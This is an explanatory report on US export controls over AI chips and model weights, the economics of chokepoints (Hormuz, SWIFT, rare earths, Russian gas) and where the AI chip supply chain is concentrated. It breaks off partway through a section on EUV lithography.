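# Physical chokepoints and export controls on AI compute and model weights

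## AI chips, data centres, model weights and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people, or for certain uses, without a government licence. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them broadly to the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2025 and 2026 it tried to extend them to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS says its chip rules aim to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

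A government that wants to control AI can try to control the chips, the data centres that house them, or the files that contain a trained model's weights. Some of these are much easier to move than others.

### Chips, data centres and weights

Running an AI model takes a very large amount of arithmetic. To produce the next word of an answer, a language model turns the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by its own stored numbers, layer after layer. Within a layer, almost none of these multiplications depends on the result of another, so a processor that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in turn. An AI chip therefore has thousands of small arithmetic units side by side, with very fast memory next to them to keep them supplied with data. Many of these chips descend from graphics processors, which is why lawyers and reporters often call them "GPUs".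 The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) defines AI chips more briefly as "high-performance processors used to train and run AI models".

The stored numbers are the model's weights, and training produces them. A developer starts with random weights, gives the model a passage of text, has it predict the next piece, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The developer repeats this over trillions of pieces of text, then saves the final weights as a file. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (treated here as weights), according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the file,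 the right software and enough chips can run the model.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights no longer change, and the chips only carry out the multiplications for each new request. A single answer takes almost no computation compared with training, but a popular service answers many requests at once, so inference also fills data centres.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips. A large training run requires roughly 10²⁶ operations, and a good chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single chip would need 10¹¹ seconds, or a little over 3,000 years. Fifty thousand chips would need about 23 days if none were ever idle. In practice, chips spend some time waiting for each other, because they must combine their corrections to the weights after each step. A large model also does not fit into one chip's memory, so chips have to pass half-finished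 results to each other. Operators therefore build data centres, which keep the chips close together, connect them with very fast links, and supply power and cooling on an industrial scale. A data centre's owner can also rent out computing time, which lets customers use the chips over a network without ever receiving one.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states with no leading AI developer can realistically run models on their own soil (inference) but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. They say that the cost of the most advanced models is growing two to three and a half times a year, and that about ninety per cent of the relevant computing power is in the United States and China. A control on chips affects both training and inference, since the same data centre can do either.

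### Following one shipment

Suppose a firm in Texas sells two hundred AI servers to a company that runs a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. The example is invented, but the arrangement is plausible. Does the Texan firm need a licence?

The first step is to classify the goods. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The code's first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and its letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for "technology", meaning know-how such as blueprints and process instructions). Advanced AI chips and the servers that hold them come under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip falls under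 3A090 only if it is powerful enough, which BIS judges largely by a score called total processing performance. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not listed are labelled EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence. The servers in the example fall under 4A090, so the firm has to go on to the next step.

Next it looks at the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI chips need a licence to go to these countries and to most countries in two other groups. Malaysia is in none of these groups. BIS imposed a separate licence requirement on it and four other countries only in November 2026, because of the risk that chips sent there would be passed on to forbidden users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception for certain buyers with US parents, but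 a company with a parent in Beijing cannot use it.

A destination is a poor guide to who ends up with the chips, and so the firm must also ask who the user is and what the user will do. BIS has several tests here:

- The Entity List names companies and people for whom specified items need a licence. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei has been on it since May 2019.
- Since October 2023 BIS has also required a licence for AI chips going to a third country if they are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The current wording extends to firms whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in any Group D:5 country.
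- Some uses need a licence whoever the user is, for instance work on weapons of mass destruction.

The Johor sale needs a licence on the headquarters test alone, and would have needed one even before November 2026. The case would have been harder to judge if a Malaysian company had owned the data centre and only rented computing time to a firm in Beijing. WilmerHale says the law on that point was "less settled" before the November rule.

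Several of these tests depend on what the exporter knows. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the tests by deliberately not asking questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then decides whether to grant the licence under a published review policy. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions. According to the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that no forbidden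 party gets remote access. An export control is therefore not necessarily a ban, and BIS can tighten or loosen it without changing the list of controlled goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a good deal of freedom. Steinfeld's law journal article *Chips, China and Choke Points* notes that BIS can issue subpoenas, run undercover investigations and make arrests, that it hears appeals against its own refusals, and that courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

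Licence requirements can still apply after the servers reach Malaysia. Sending them from the Johor company to Thailand would be a reexport, and handing them to another user inside Malaysia would be an in-country transfer. Each can need its own licence.

### The foreign direct product rule

The Texan sale began on US soil, so US jurisdiction over it is clear, but many AI chips never enter the United States. A US firm designs the chip, a contract factory in Taiwan makes it, and it can ship directly from there to the customer. BIS can still regulate these chips under the foreign direct product rules, which cover goods that factories abroad make with US technology or equipment. When BIS consolidated these rules in February 2022, it explained that they determine whether a foreign-made item falls under US export controls (Federal Register, 2022), which is a separate question from whether the item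 needs a licence.

The foreign-direct product rule that covers AI chips is the advanced computing rule, in paragraph (h) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024).

1. Look at what went into the chip. The rule can apply if the chip is the "direct product" of software or technology that is itself under US control and has one of the listed ECCNs. BIS defines a direct product as the immediate product of using that technology or software. The US designer's technical files for making a 3A090 chip are technology of this kind, and the factory uses them to make the chip. That is enough to pass this step.
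2. If the design does not settle it, look at the factory. The rule can also apply if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and that includes testing equipment. Read literally, one indispensable machine will do. A chip that a Taiwanese firm designed without US help could therefore still come under the rule because of the tools that made it.
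3. Look at what came out. The finished item must be an advanced chip or computer, in practice one under 3A090 or 4A090 or a related entry. A chip for a washing machine falls out here, however many US tools the factory owns.
4. Look at where it is going. In its text of November 2024 BIS confined the rule to certain country groups, plus companies anywhere in the world with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Group D:5. The scope is now worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so this step no longer lets a chip out.

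A chip that passes the test is "subject to the EAR". The factory in Taiwan then has to work through the same questions about destination, user and use as the firm in Texas. It needs a US licence to ship the chip to Shenzhen. A shipment to a German manufacturer with no owner in a restricted country is still under US rules but usually needs no licence.

A distributor further down the supply chain may not know which machines made a chip. BIS therefore offers a model certificate in which a supplier states that the item would be subject to US rules if it went to a restricted destination or user. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not accept it as a substitute for the buyer's other checks.

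Steinfeld counts eight foreign direct product rules, most of them from after 2018, and says they appeal to policymakers because BIS can aim them at a single industry or company without going to Congress. BIS did so in August 2020, when it widened one of the rules to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips. The rules' reach depends on how widely manufacturers use US technology as well as on legal drafting, because a factory with no US software, know-how or equipment anywhere in its production would lie outside them. BIS also cannot simply send its agents into a plant in Taiwan, so compliance there depends heavily on the company's wish to keep its US tools and customers, and on the local government's help.

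### Deemed exports and "is informed" letters

An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If a chip firm in California lets an engineer who is a Chinese citizen read the production files for a controlled chip, BIS treats that as an export of the technology to China. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is called a deemed export. A release can be as little as a conversation or a look at a blueprint. The rule does not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals, and it does not cover compiled programs, which a machine can run but a person cannot readily read. A similar release in a third country, such as to an Iranian engineer in a Taiwanese office, is a deemed reexport.

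The idea makes sense for know-how, which people carry in their heads. It also means that a strict control can reach a company's own staff, as happened in June 2026 at Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. The government sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice to one named company that it needs a licence for particular exports, which leaves everyone else's duties unchanged. The letter covered two models and, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

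BIS sends such letters under clauses in the regulations that allow it to "inform" a person of a licence requirement. The clause in Anthropic's letter, § 744.22(b), applies to any item subject to the EAR where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. The item need not already require a licence for that destination. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule has a similar clause for data centres.

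The government can issue a letter quickly and need not publish it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, accepts that events often move faster than rulemaking, but worries that a series of such decisions can become a framework before anyone has set it out as one. He contrasts this with public rules, which the people affected can comment on first. That contrast is a bit overstated for export controls. Steinfeld points out that the 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult before it makes a rule, and the big chip rules have been "interim final rules", which an agency can put into force before considering comments. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, with comments open for another 60 days. A public rule still provides a text that everyone can read and that applies to competitors alike. The Anthropic letter became public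 only in part, largely through a copy seen by Bloomberg News and quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

### The main US measures, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". An executive order prescribed the new term, but the chips are the same. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 never had any practical effect as a whole, though it appears as current law in many older guides. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but BIS dropped it that month amid protests from industry and allied governments.

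The table's first entry follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The end date of the Anthropic measure comes from Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China. |
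| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens them and covers chips sent to third countries for Chinese-headquartered firms. |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide chip licensing and a first control on model weights. |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic requires licences for two AI models; it lifts the requirement on 30 June. |
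| 19 November 2026 | The rule on remote access to chips takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

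## What makes a place or a supplier a chokepoint

A chokepoint was originally a narrow place, such as a mountain pass or a strait, where a small force could stop a much larger one. Writers on trade and technology also apply the word, often loosely, to companies, machines and payment systems. The conditions under which a narrow place gives anyone power are easiest to see in the naval case.

### From straits to four conditions

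Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, observed in *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890) that ships can cross the sea in any direction but in practice keep to a few well-worn routes. In *Naval Strategy* (1911), he judged the value of holding a strait partly by how much farther an enemy would have to sail without it. The British historian Julian Corbett, in *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911), defined command of the sea as control of the routes across it. A fleet could stop an enemy's trade by waiting near the ports, or where the land forced the routes together, instead of searching the whole ocean.

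The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the usual modern example of a chokepoint. About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through it in 2025, around a quarter of all oil shipped by sea, according to the International Energy Agency's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The strait is 54 kilometres wide at its narrowest, but the shipping channels are less than four kilometres wide. The Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Sumatra, carries at least as much oil, but a tanker kept out of it could take other Indonesian straits and arrive a few days late. A tanker loading in Kuwait has no detour, because Hormuz is the only way out of the Gulf by sea.

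The comparison suggests four conditions:

1. The flow has to pass through the place.
2. Someone can close it.
3. Users cannot find a substitute in time.
4. Closing it costs the closer less than it costs the target.

A place, supplier or input is a chokepoint if it meets the first three conditions. The cost condition concerns whether anyone would gain from closing it.

Hormuz only partly met these conditions. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have pipelines to ports outside the strait, and the IEA put their spare capacity in early 2026 at 3.5 to 5.5 million barrels a day, roughly a fifth of the strait's flow. Because Iran shares the strait with Oman, it could not close the strait by law, but it could with mines and missiles.

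Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked. Oil flows through the strait fell to an average of 2.7 million barrels a day from March to May, and North Sea crude reached a record $144 a barrel, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). World consumption fell by much less than the flow did, and the IEA estimated that in the second quarter it was almost 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Saudi Arabia raised exports from its Red Sea port of Yanbu from 2 million barrels a day to more than 5 million. Companies and governments drew down stocks by an average of 3.8 million barrels a day, American exports reached a record, and China, which had been building up its stocks for months, cut crude imports by 40 per cent. Some of this was luck, because the market had a large surplus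 when the war began. Drawing down stocks also works only until they run out.

A place can be more of a chokepoint for some goods than for others, so it makes little sense to use the term without naming the goods. The energy research group EPRINC notes that crude oil had alternative routes out of the Gulf, while refined products and liquefied gas had nothing comparable. In November, WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026) reported from IEA figures that Gulf exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas were still at about half their pre-war level, although total oil supply from the Gulf had risen strongly.

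Forecasters misjudged how much Iran would lose by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Fortune (2025) reported in June that many analysts thought closure unlikely because nearly all of Iran's own oil exports went through the strait. The IEA still rated lasting disruption as unlikely in February 2026. These judgements compared closure with ordinary peacetime trade, but by March Iran was under attack, and the United States soon blockaded its ports, so Iran had much less trade left to lose. Iran could also choose which ships to stop. By November ships from India, China, Iraq and Qatar could pass freely, though the Indian and Chinese ships paid tolls, according to an Iranian official quoted in RMF24's *Iran znosi ograniczenia w cieśninie Ormuz dla wybranych krajów*. What a country loses by closing a passage therefore depends on the best it could expect if it kept the passage open, and it loses less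 if it can let some users through. Export licences let a government be selective in the same way.

Closing a passage also gives its users a reason to build around it. Iraq, which lost about $60 billion by its foreign minister's estimate, has begun talks on pipelines through Jordan and Syria (PortNews, *Iraq resumes oil exports through Hormuz near Oman*). The IEA counts 7 million barrels a day of additional bypass capacity under construction or consideration across the region, at a cost of about $40 billion (Shafaq News, *IEA*, 2026). If companies build all of it, Hormuz will be a weaker chokepoint for crude oil than it was in 2025.

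### Trade partners and network hubs

A supplier can hold the same kind of position as a strait. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade with its neighbours. He argued, according to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), that trade can benefit both sides unequally and that this inequality is a source of power. In his clearest example, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade in 1938, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Either government could stop the trade, but only Germany could do so with little effect on its own economy.

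Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade adds to a country's power. Imports can strengthen the country directly, for example by supplying its arms industry, which he called the supply effect. Trade can also make a partner dependent and therefore open to pressure, which he called the influence effect. He thought this influence depended on how much the partner gained from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and the domestic interests that had grown up around it. He advised small countries to avoid relying too heavily on any one great power, and he devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. A version of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is now a standard measure of market concentration.

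His cases involved two countries at a time. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, applied the argument to networks in which many users connect through a few hubs. They draw on research showing that large networks often develop a handful of hubs with far more connections than the rest. Earlier liberal writers on globalisation had expected these networks to spread power, since everyone in them depends on everyone else. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect.

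SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers, has been used both to gather information and to cut off access. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European Union rules, after American pressure. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions that could make them cut other states out of the network. Farrell and Newman use this contrast to show that a state needs both a hub on its territory and an agency with the legal power to give the order.

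For chips, the United States has such an agency in BIS.

Watching users and shutting them out also conflict in practice, because a government that cuts a user off can no longer watch that user's traffic. The user may then move to another network.

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, gives reason to doubt that the theory carries over to physical goods. A payment system is worth more to each bank the more other banks use it, so a rival system starts out nearly useless, and a bank that leaves the main one loses its connection to all the others. By contrast, an oil refinery in Osaka gains nothing when one in Busan buys the same crude, and it can switch suppliers alone. Drezner finds few successes for this kind of coercion in energy and transport, and suggests that heavy government involvement in both sectors made customers wary of becoming dependent. He also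 warns that analysts apply the theory's vocabulary to almost anything, which inflates threats.

The objection is strong for commodities but weaker for goods that become cheaper or better with scale. Economic models by Clayton and his co-authors treat economies of scale much like the network effect in payments: customers concentrate on the largest producer, competitors never reach an efficient size, and so the alternatives stay poor. Drezner himself observes that technologies with very large fixed costs are harder to disrupt. This applies more to ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, than to an oilfield. Advanced chips therefore fall somewhere between crude oil and SWIFT.

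### What it costs to lose a supplier

The harm from losing a supplier that provides half of an input, or nine tenths of it, depends on how readily buyers can switch to other suppliers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written here as s. If s is 3, a 1 per cent rise in one supplier's price relative to the others' reduces purchases from it by about 3 per cent relative to purchases from the others.

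The standard model assumes that s stays constant. Each supplier then contributes a certain amount to the buyer's options, more if it is cheap or its product suits the buyer well. Call the sum of these contributions T. For s greater than 1 the model has two convenient properties:

- The cost of one unit of the combined input is T^(−1/(s − 1)), so more or better suppliers mean a lower cost.
- Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its share of T.

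Now remove a supplier with a share w of spending. It takes the fraction w of T with it, leaving (1 − w)T. Putting that into the cost formula and dividing by the old cost gives the factor by which the input becomes dearer:

(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

If s is 3, the exponent is −1/2. Losing half the supply multiplies the cost by the square root of 2, or about 1.4, and losing nine tenths multiplies it by the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

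| Share of spending lost (w) | Cost multiple at s = 1.78 | At s = 3 | At s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | about 370 | 10 | 2.5 |

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) bases its measure of a great power's leverage on this expression. It sets s at 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, though it calls such elasticities notoriously hard to estimate. Leverage rises steeply as a supplier approaches full control, so a rise from 90 to 99 per cent matters far more than one from 50 to 59. At s = 3, reducing control from 95 to 85 per cent cuts the multiple from about 4.5 to 2.6. A target country can therefore make itself much safer by adding a second supplier with a modest market share, without giving up most of its trade.

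A large multiple may cause only a small loss if the buyer spends little on the input. If an input makes up 2 per cent of a manufacturer's costs and its price triples, total costs rise by only about 4 per cent if the manufacturer keeps buying the same amount. Clayton and colleagues weight the formula by how much the target spends on each input and allow for production at home, which makes large economies harder to hurt. They also assume that the remaining suppliers keep selling at their old prices. After a big cut-off, buyers would bid those prices up, so the formula is likely to understate the damage when the target is large or the other suppliers are already at capacity.

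The formula works only when s is above 1. As s falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and at 1 or below the model's output is zero once an input is gone. Such inputs are complements. A car factory with no tyres cannot make up for them with extra windscreens. If it loses only some of its tyres, the price of the rest can rise sharply. At s = 0.1, losing a tenth of the supply would almost triple the price buyers were willing to pay for the rest.

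A buyer has less room to substitute in the first weeks after losing a supplier than it does later. It has signed contracts and tuned its machines to one supplier's product, and a new supplier may need months of testing before buyers trust it, or years to build a plant. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) estimates that the elasticity of trade with respect to tariffs is about 0.76 in the first year and about 2 after seven to ten years. These are averages over many goods and only a rough guide to s for a particular good, but they rise from below 1 to well above it. An input that is irreplaceable now can therefore become replaceable within a decade, though at a higher price. The estimates of leverage by Clayton and colleagues are for the medium run, after buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases.

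A target can do much of its adjusting before it is cut off. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect.

### Denial and coercion

A government may use a chokepoint for denial, withholding something so that a rival lacks it, or for coercion, threatening to withhold it so that the rival changes its behavior. These purposes fit Hirschman's two effects well, since denial reduces what a country gains directly from its imports and coercion exploits its dependence.

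A policy of denial can succeed without changing the rival's mind, as long as the rival goes without the good. The state that controls the chokepoint has to keep it closed for as long as that matters, and it loses sales the whole time. Coercion works best when a threat alone is enough and nothing has to be closed. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound during a run on the currency, and Britain withdrew its troops from the canal.

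According to *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), a government will give in to economic coercion only if complying would harm it less than losing the supply. A threat to cut its income by 1 per cent therefore cannot win a concession that it values at 5 per cent. The threat must also be believable, which is difficult because cutting off the supply usually hurts whoever does it too. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a great power may accept that harm in one dispute so that other countries believe its threats in the next. The target also needs assurance that the supply will continue if it complies, because otherwise it has little reason to concede.

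It is difficult to use the same goods both to deny a rival supply and to keep leverage over it. A rival that has already lost the supply has less to fear from further threats and has begun to look for substitutes. A seller that wants to keep its leverage has to keep selling, which gives the rival the goods that denial would withhold.

Iran's closure of Hormuz is mainly an attempt at coercion. Iran's conditions for ending the conflict included an end to the US naval blockade and sanctions and the release of frozen funds, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Latest*. About four months into the war, the United States and Iran reached an agreement that aimed to reopen the strait, according to the IEA, but by November 2026 they had not agreed to end the conflict. By then the closure had caused the largest energy supply shock on record, so heavy damage to a target, let alone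 to bystanders, does not guarantee a concession.

### Oil, ball bearings, rare earths and gas

Four older cases allow a longer view.

Before 1941 Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. That July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the US government froze Japan's assets and oil sales stopped. Japan had stocks but no comparable supplier, and Washington hoped it would withdraw. Instead, Japan went to war and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo met every condition on the list, but it failed disastrously as coercion because Japan could try to take oil by force rather than give in or go without.

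Japan had to bring its new oil supply home by sea, where the United States eventually cut it off. Japan's crude oil imports fell from about 22 million barrels in 1940 to 3 million in 1941, then recovered to nearly 10 million in 1943, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a post-war government inquiry. American submarines then sank so many tankers that imports fell below 2 million barrels in 1944 and almost to nothing in 1945. The Japanese navy had to keep much of its fleet near the oilfields, far from its home bases, and the air forces cut pilot training. Japan tried making fuel from coal and pine roots, with very poor results. But the blockade took well over two years to become effective, and the United States lost 52 submarines over the whole war. A chokepoint that takes this long to work and involves such losses is less useful to a country that needs results within months.

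The German town of Schweinfurt is the standard example of a supplier wrongly identified as a chokepoint. It made roughly half of Germany's ball bearings, which almost every vehicle, aircraft and machine tool needed. The US Army Air Forces attacked it on 17 August 1943, together with an aircraft factory at Regensburg, and again on 14 October, losing 60 bombers each time. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that bearing output fell by 38 per cent after the first raid and by 67 per cent after the second. But the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids measurably affected essential war production.

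German factories had larger stocks of bearings than the planners had supposed. Engineers redesigned equipment to use plain bearings where they could, firms bought more from Sweden, and many machine tools survived under the collapsed roofs. After their losses, the Americans did not return in force for four months, which gave Speer time to disperse production. Mancur Olson argued in *The Economics of Target Selection for the Combined Bomber Offensive* (1962) that planners of this kind tend to confuse a product's importance with the difficulty of replacing it. In terms of the formula, the American planners had estimated w and neglected s. They had also assumed that a bombed factory stays closed.

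China's pressure on Japan in 2010 is a weaker case than it first appears. China then mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets and other products. In September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands, traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped. Japan released the captain within days, but China was also applying other kinds of pressure, and the stoppage continued for about two months after the release. Some economists doubt that there was a full embargo. Evenett and Fritz, in *Revisiting the China–Japan Rare Earths Dispute of 2010* (2023), found little sign of one in the trade data.

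Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* (2021), attribute the modest damage to how firms adapted. Users had stocks and found ways to use less, some material left China despite the restrictions, and new mines outside China were already on the way. Prices of some rare earths did rise more than tenfold by mid-2011, but China's general export quotas and speculation were a large part of the reason, and prices later collapsed. Drezner counts the episode as at best a short-term success that weakened China's position afterwards. China's share of world mining fell to around 60 per cent by the end of the decade. At s = 3, that fall would have cut the cost of losing Chinese ore from nearly six times the normal price to about 1.6 times. China's share of refining fell far less, so refining remained a chokepoint, which China used in its controls of 2025 and 2026.

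Russia supplied about 55 per cent of Germany's gas imports in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* (2022) that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's national output by between 0.5 and 3 per cent. They used values of s far below 1, meaning that firms could replace gas with other inputs only with great difficulty. Industry leaders predicted much larger losses, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called reliance on such models irresponsible.

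Germany did not impose the ban, but Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, reduced the flow from June 2022 and stopped deliveries through the main pipeline at the start of September. The German economy grew by more than 1 per cent that year and shrank by less than 1 per cent in 2023. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) found that gas consumption had fallen by about a fifth. Norway and other neighbours sent more gas, and Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022. Some chemical firms stopped making the products that needed the most gas and imported them instead, so that other manufacturers could carry on.

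The outcome supports the forecast but is an imperfect test of it. Germany had several more months to prepare than a March embargo would have allowed, the winter was mild, and the government spent heavily to shield households and firms. Energy-intensive industry still suffered badly. But the predictions of collapse were wrong, largely because they treated losing one supplier's gas as losing all gas. Norwegian gas can replace Russian gas, up to the capacity of pipelines and terminals. Most users never had to do without gas, which would have been far harder.

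Russia did not get the concession it presumably wanted, since Germany went on supporting Ukraine. Gazprom lost most of its European market and in 2023 had its first annual loss in more than two decades. It had built its largest pipelines to Europe, so it could not easily sell the same gas to anyone else.

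## Where the supply of AI chips is concentrated

An AI chip passes through companies in several countries before it reaches a data centre, and at some steps one company has nearly the whole market. Whether those steps are chokepoints depends on how each one works and what else a buyer could use. Schweinfurt, for example, made half of Germany's ball bearings, but the German war economy kept functioning after the city was bombed.

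### From a design to a server

Nvidia designs accelerators, which are chips built for AI work. Its engineers describe the circuit in code, and design software turns the code into a layout of tens of billions of transistors and checks it for faults. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the layout to TSMC in Taiwan.

TSMC builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch or deposit material where the pattern allows. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. A memory company, usually South Korean, makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts the processor and several stacks of memory on a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Finally, an assembler such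 as Foxconn builds the modules into servers.

Most of the shares in the table come from *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a working paper that compiles market data as of July 2026. TSMC's share comes from *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026), and Foxconn's is the company's own estimate. The replacement times in the last column are rough judgements because nobody publishes comparable figures.

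| Step | Leading firms and market share | Jurisdiction | Rough time for China to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens: 74% together | United States, Germany | 3–7 years for the newest processes |
| Chip design | Nvidia: about 86% of AI accelerators | United States | Weaker designs already on sale |
| EUV machines | ASML: 100% | Netherlands; United States and Germany for key parts | 2030 at the earliest |
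| EUV mirrors | Zeiss: 100% | Germany | As for EUV machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC: 72.5% of contract chipmaking | Taiwan | 5–10 years for the newest processes |
| HBM | SK hynix: about 57%; Samsung and Micron: just over 20% each | South Korea, United States | 1–3 years to volume production, longer to catch up |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: about 90% | Taiwan | 1–3 years |
| Server assembly | Foxconn: about 40% | Taiwan, with plants in many countries | None needed |

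Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the market shares in per cent, to compare how concentrated the steps are. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of leading AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below that threshold, while HBM scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000. The HBM score fits a split of 57, 22 and 21 per cent, since 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174.

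Some of these figures are dated or depend on what is counted. TSMC's share covers everything that contract factories make, including simple chips. It rose from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is higher, but the usual figure of 92 per cent for Taiwan comes from a 2021 report, before TSMC began production in Arizona. The HBM shares are from 2025, and Samsung has since gained ground, according to a Counterpoint Research analyst in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). The packaging figure refers to CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own method, so it depends on which rival methods one counts.

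### Why EUV machines are hard to copy

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its optics:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

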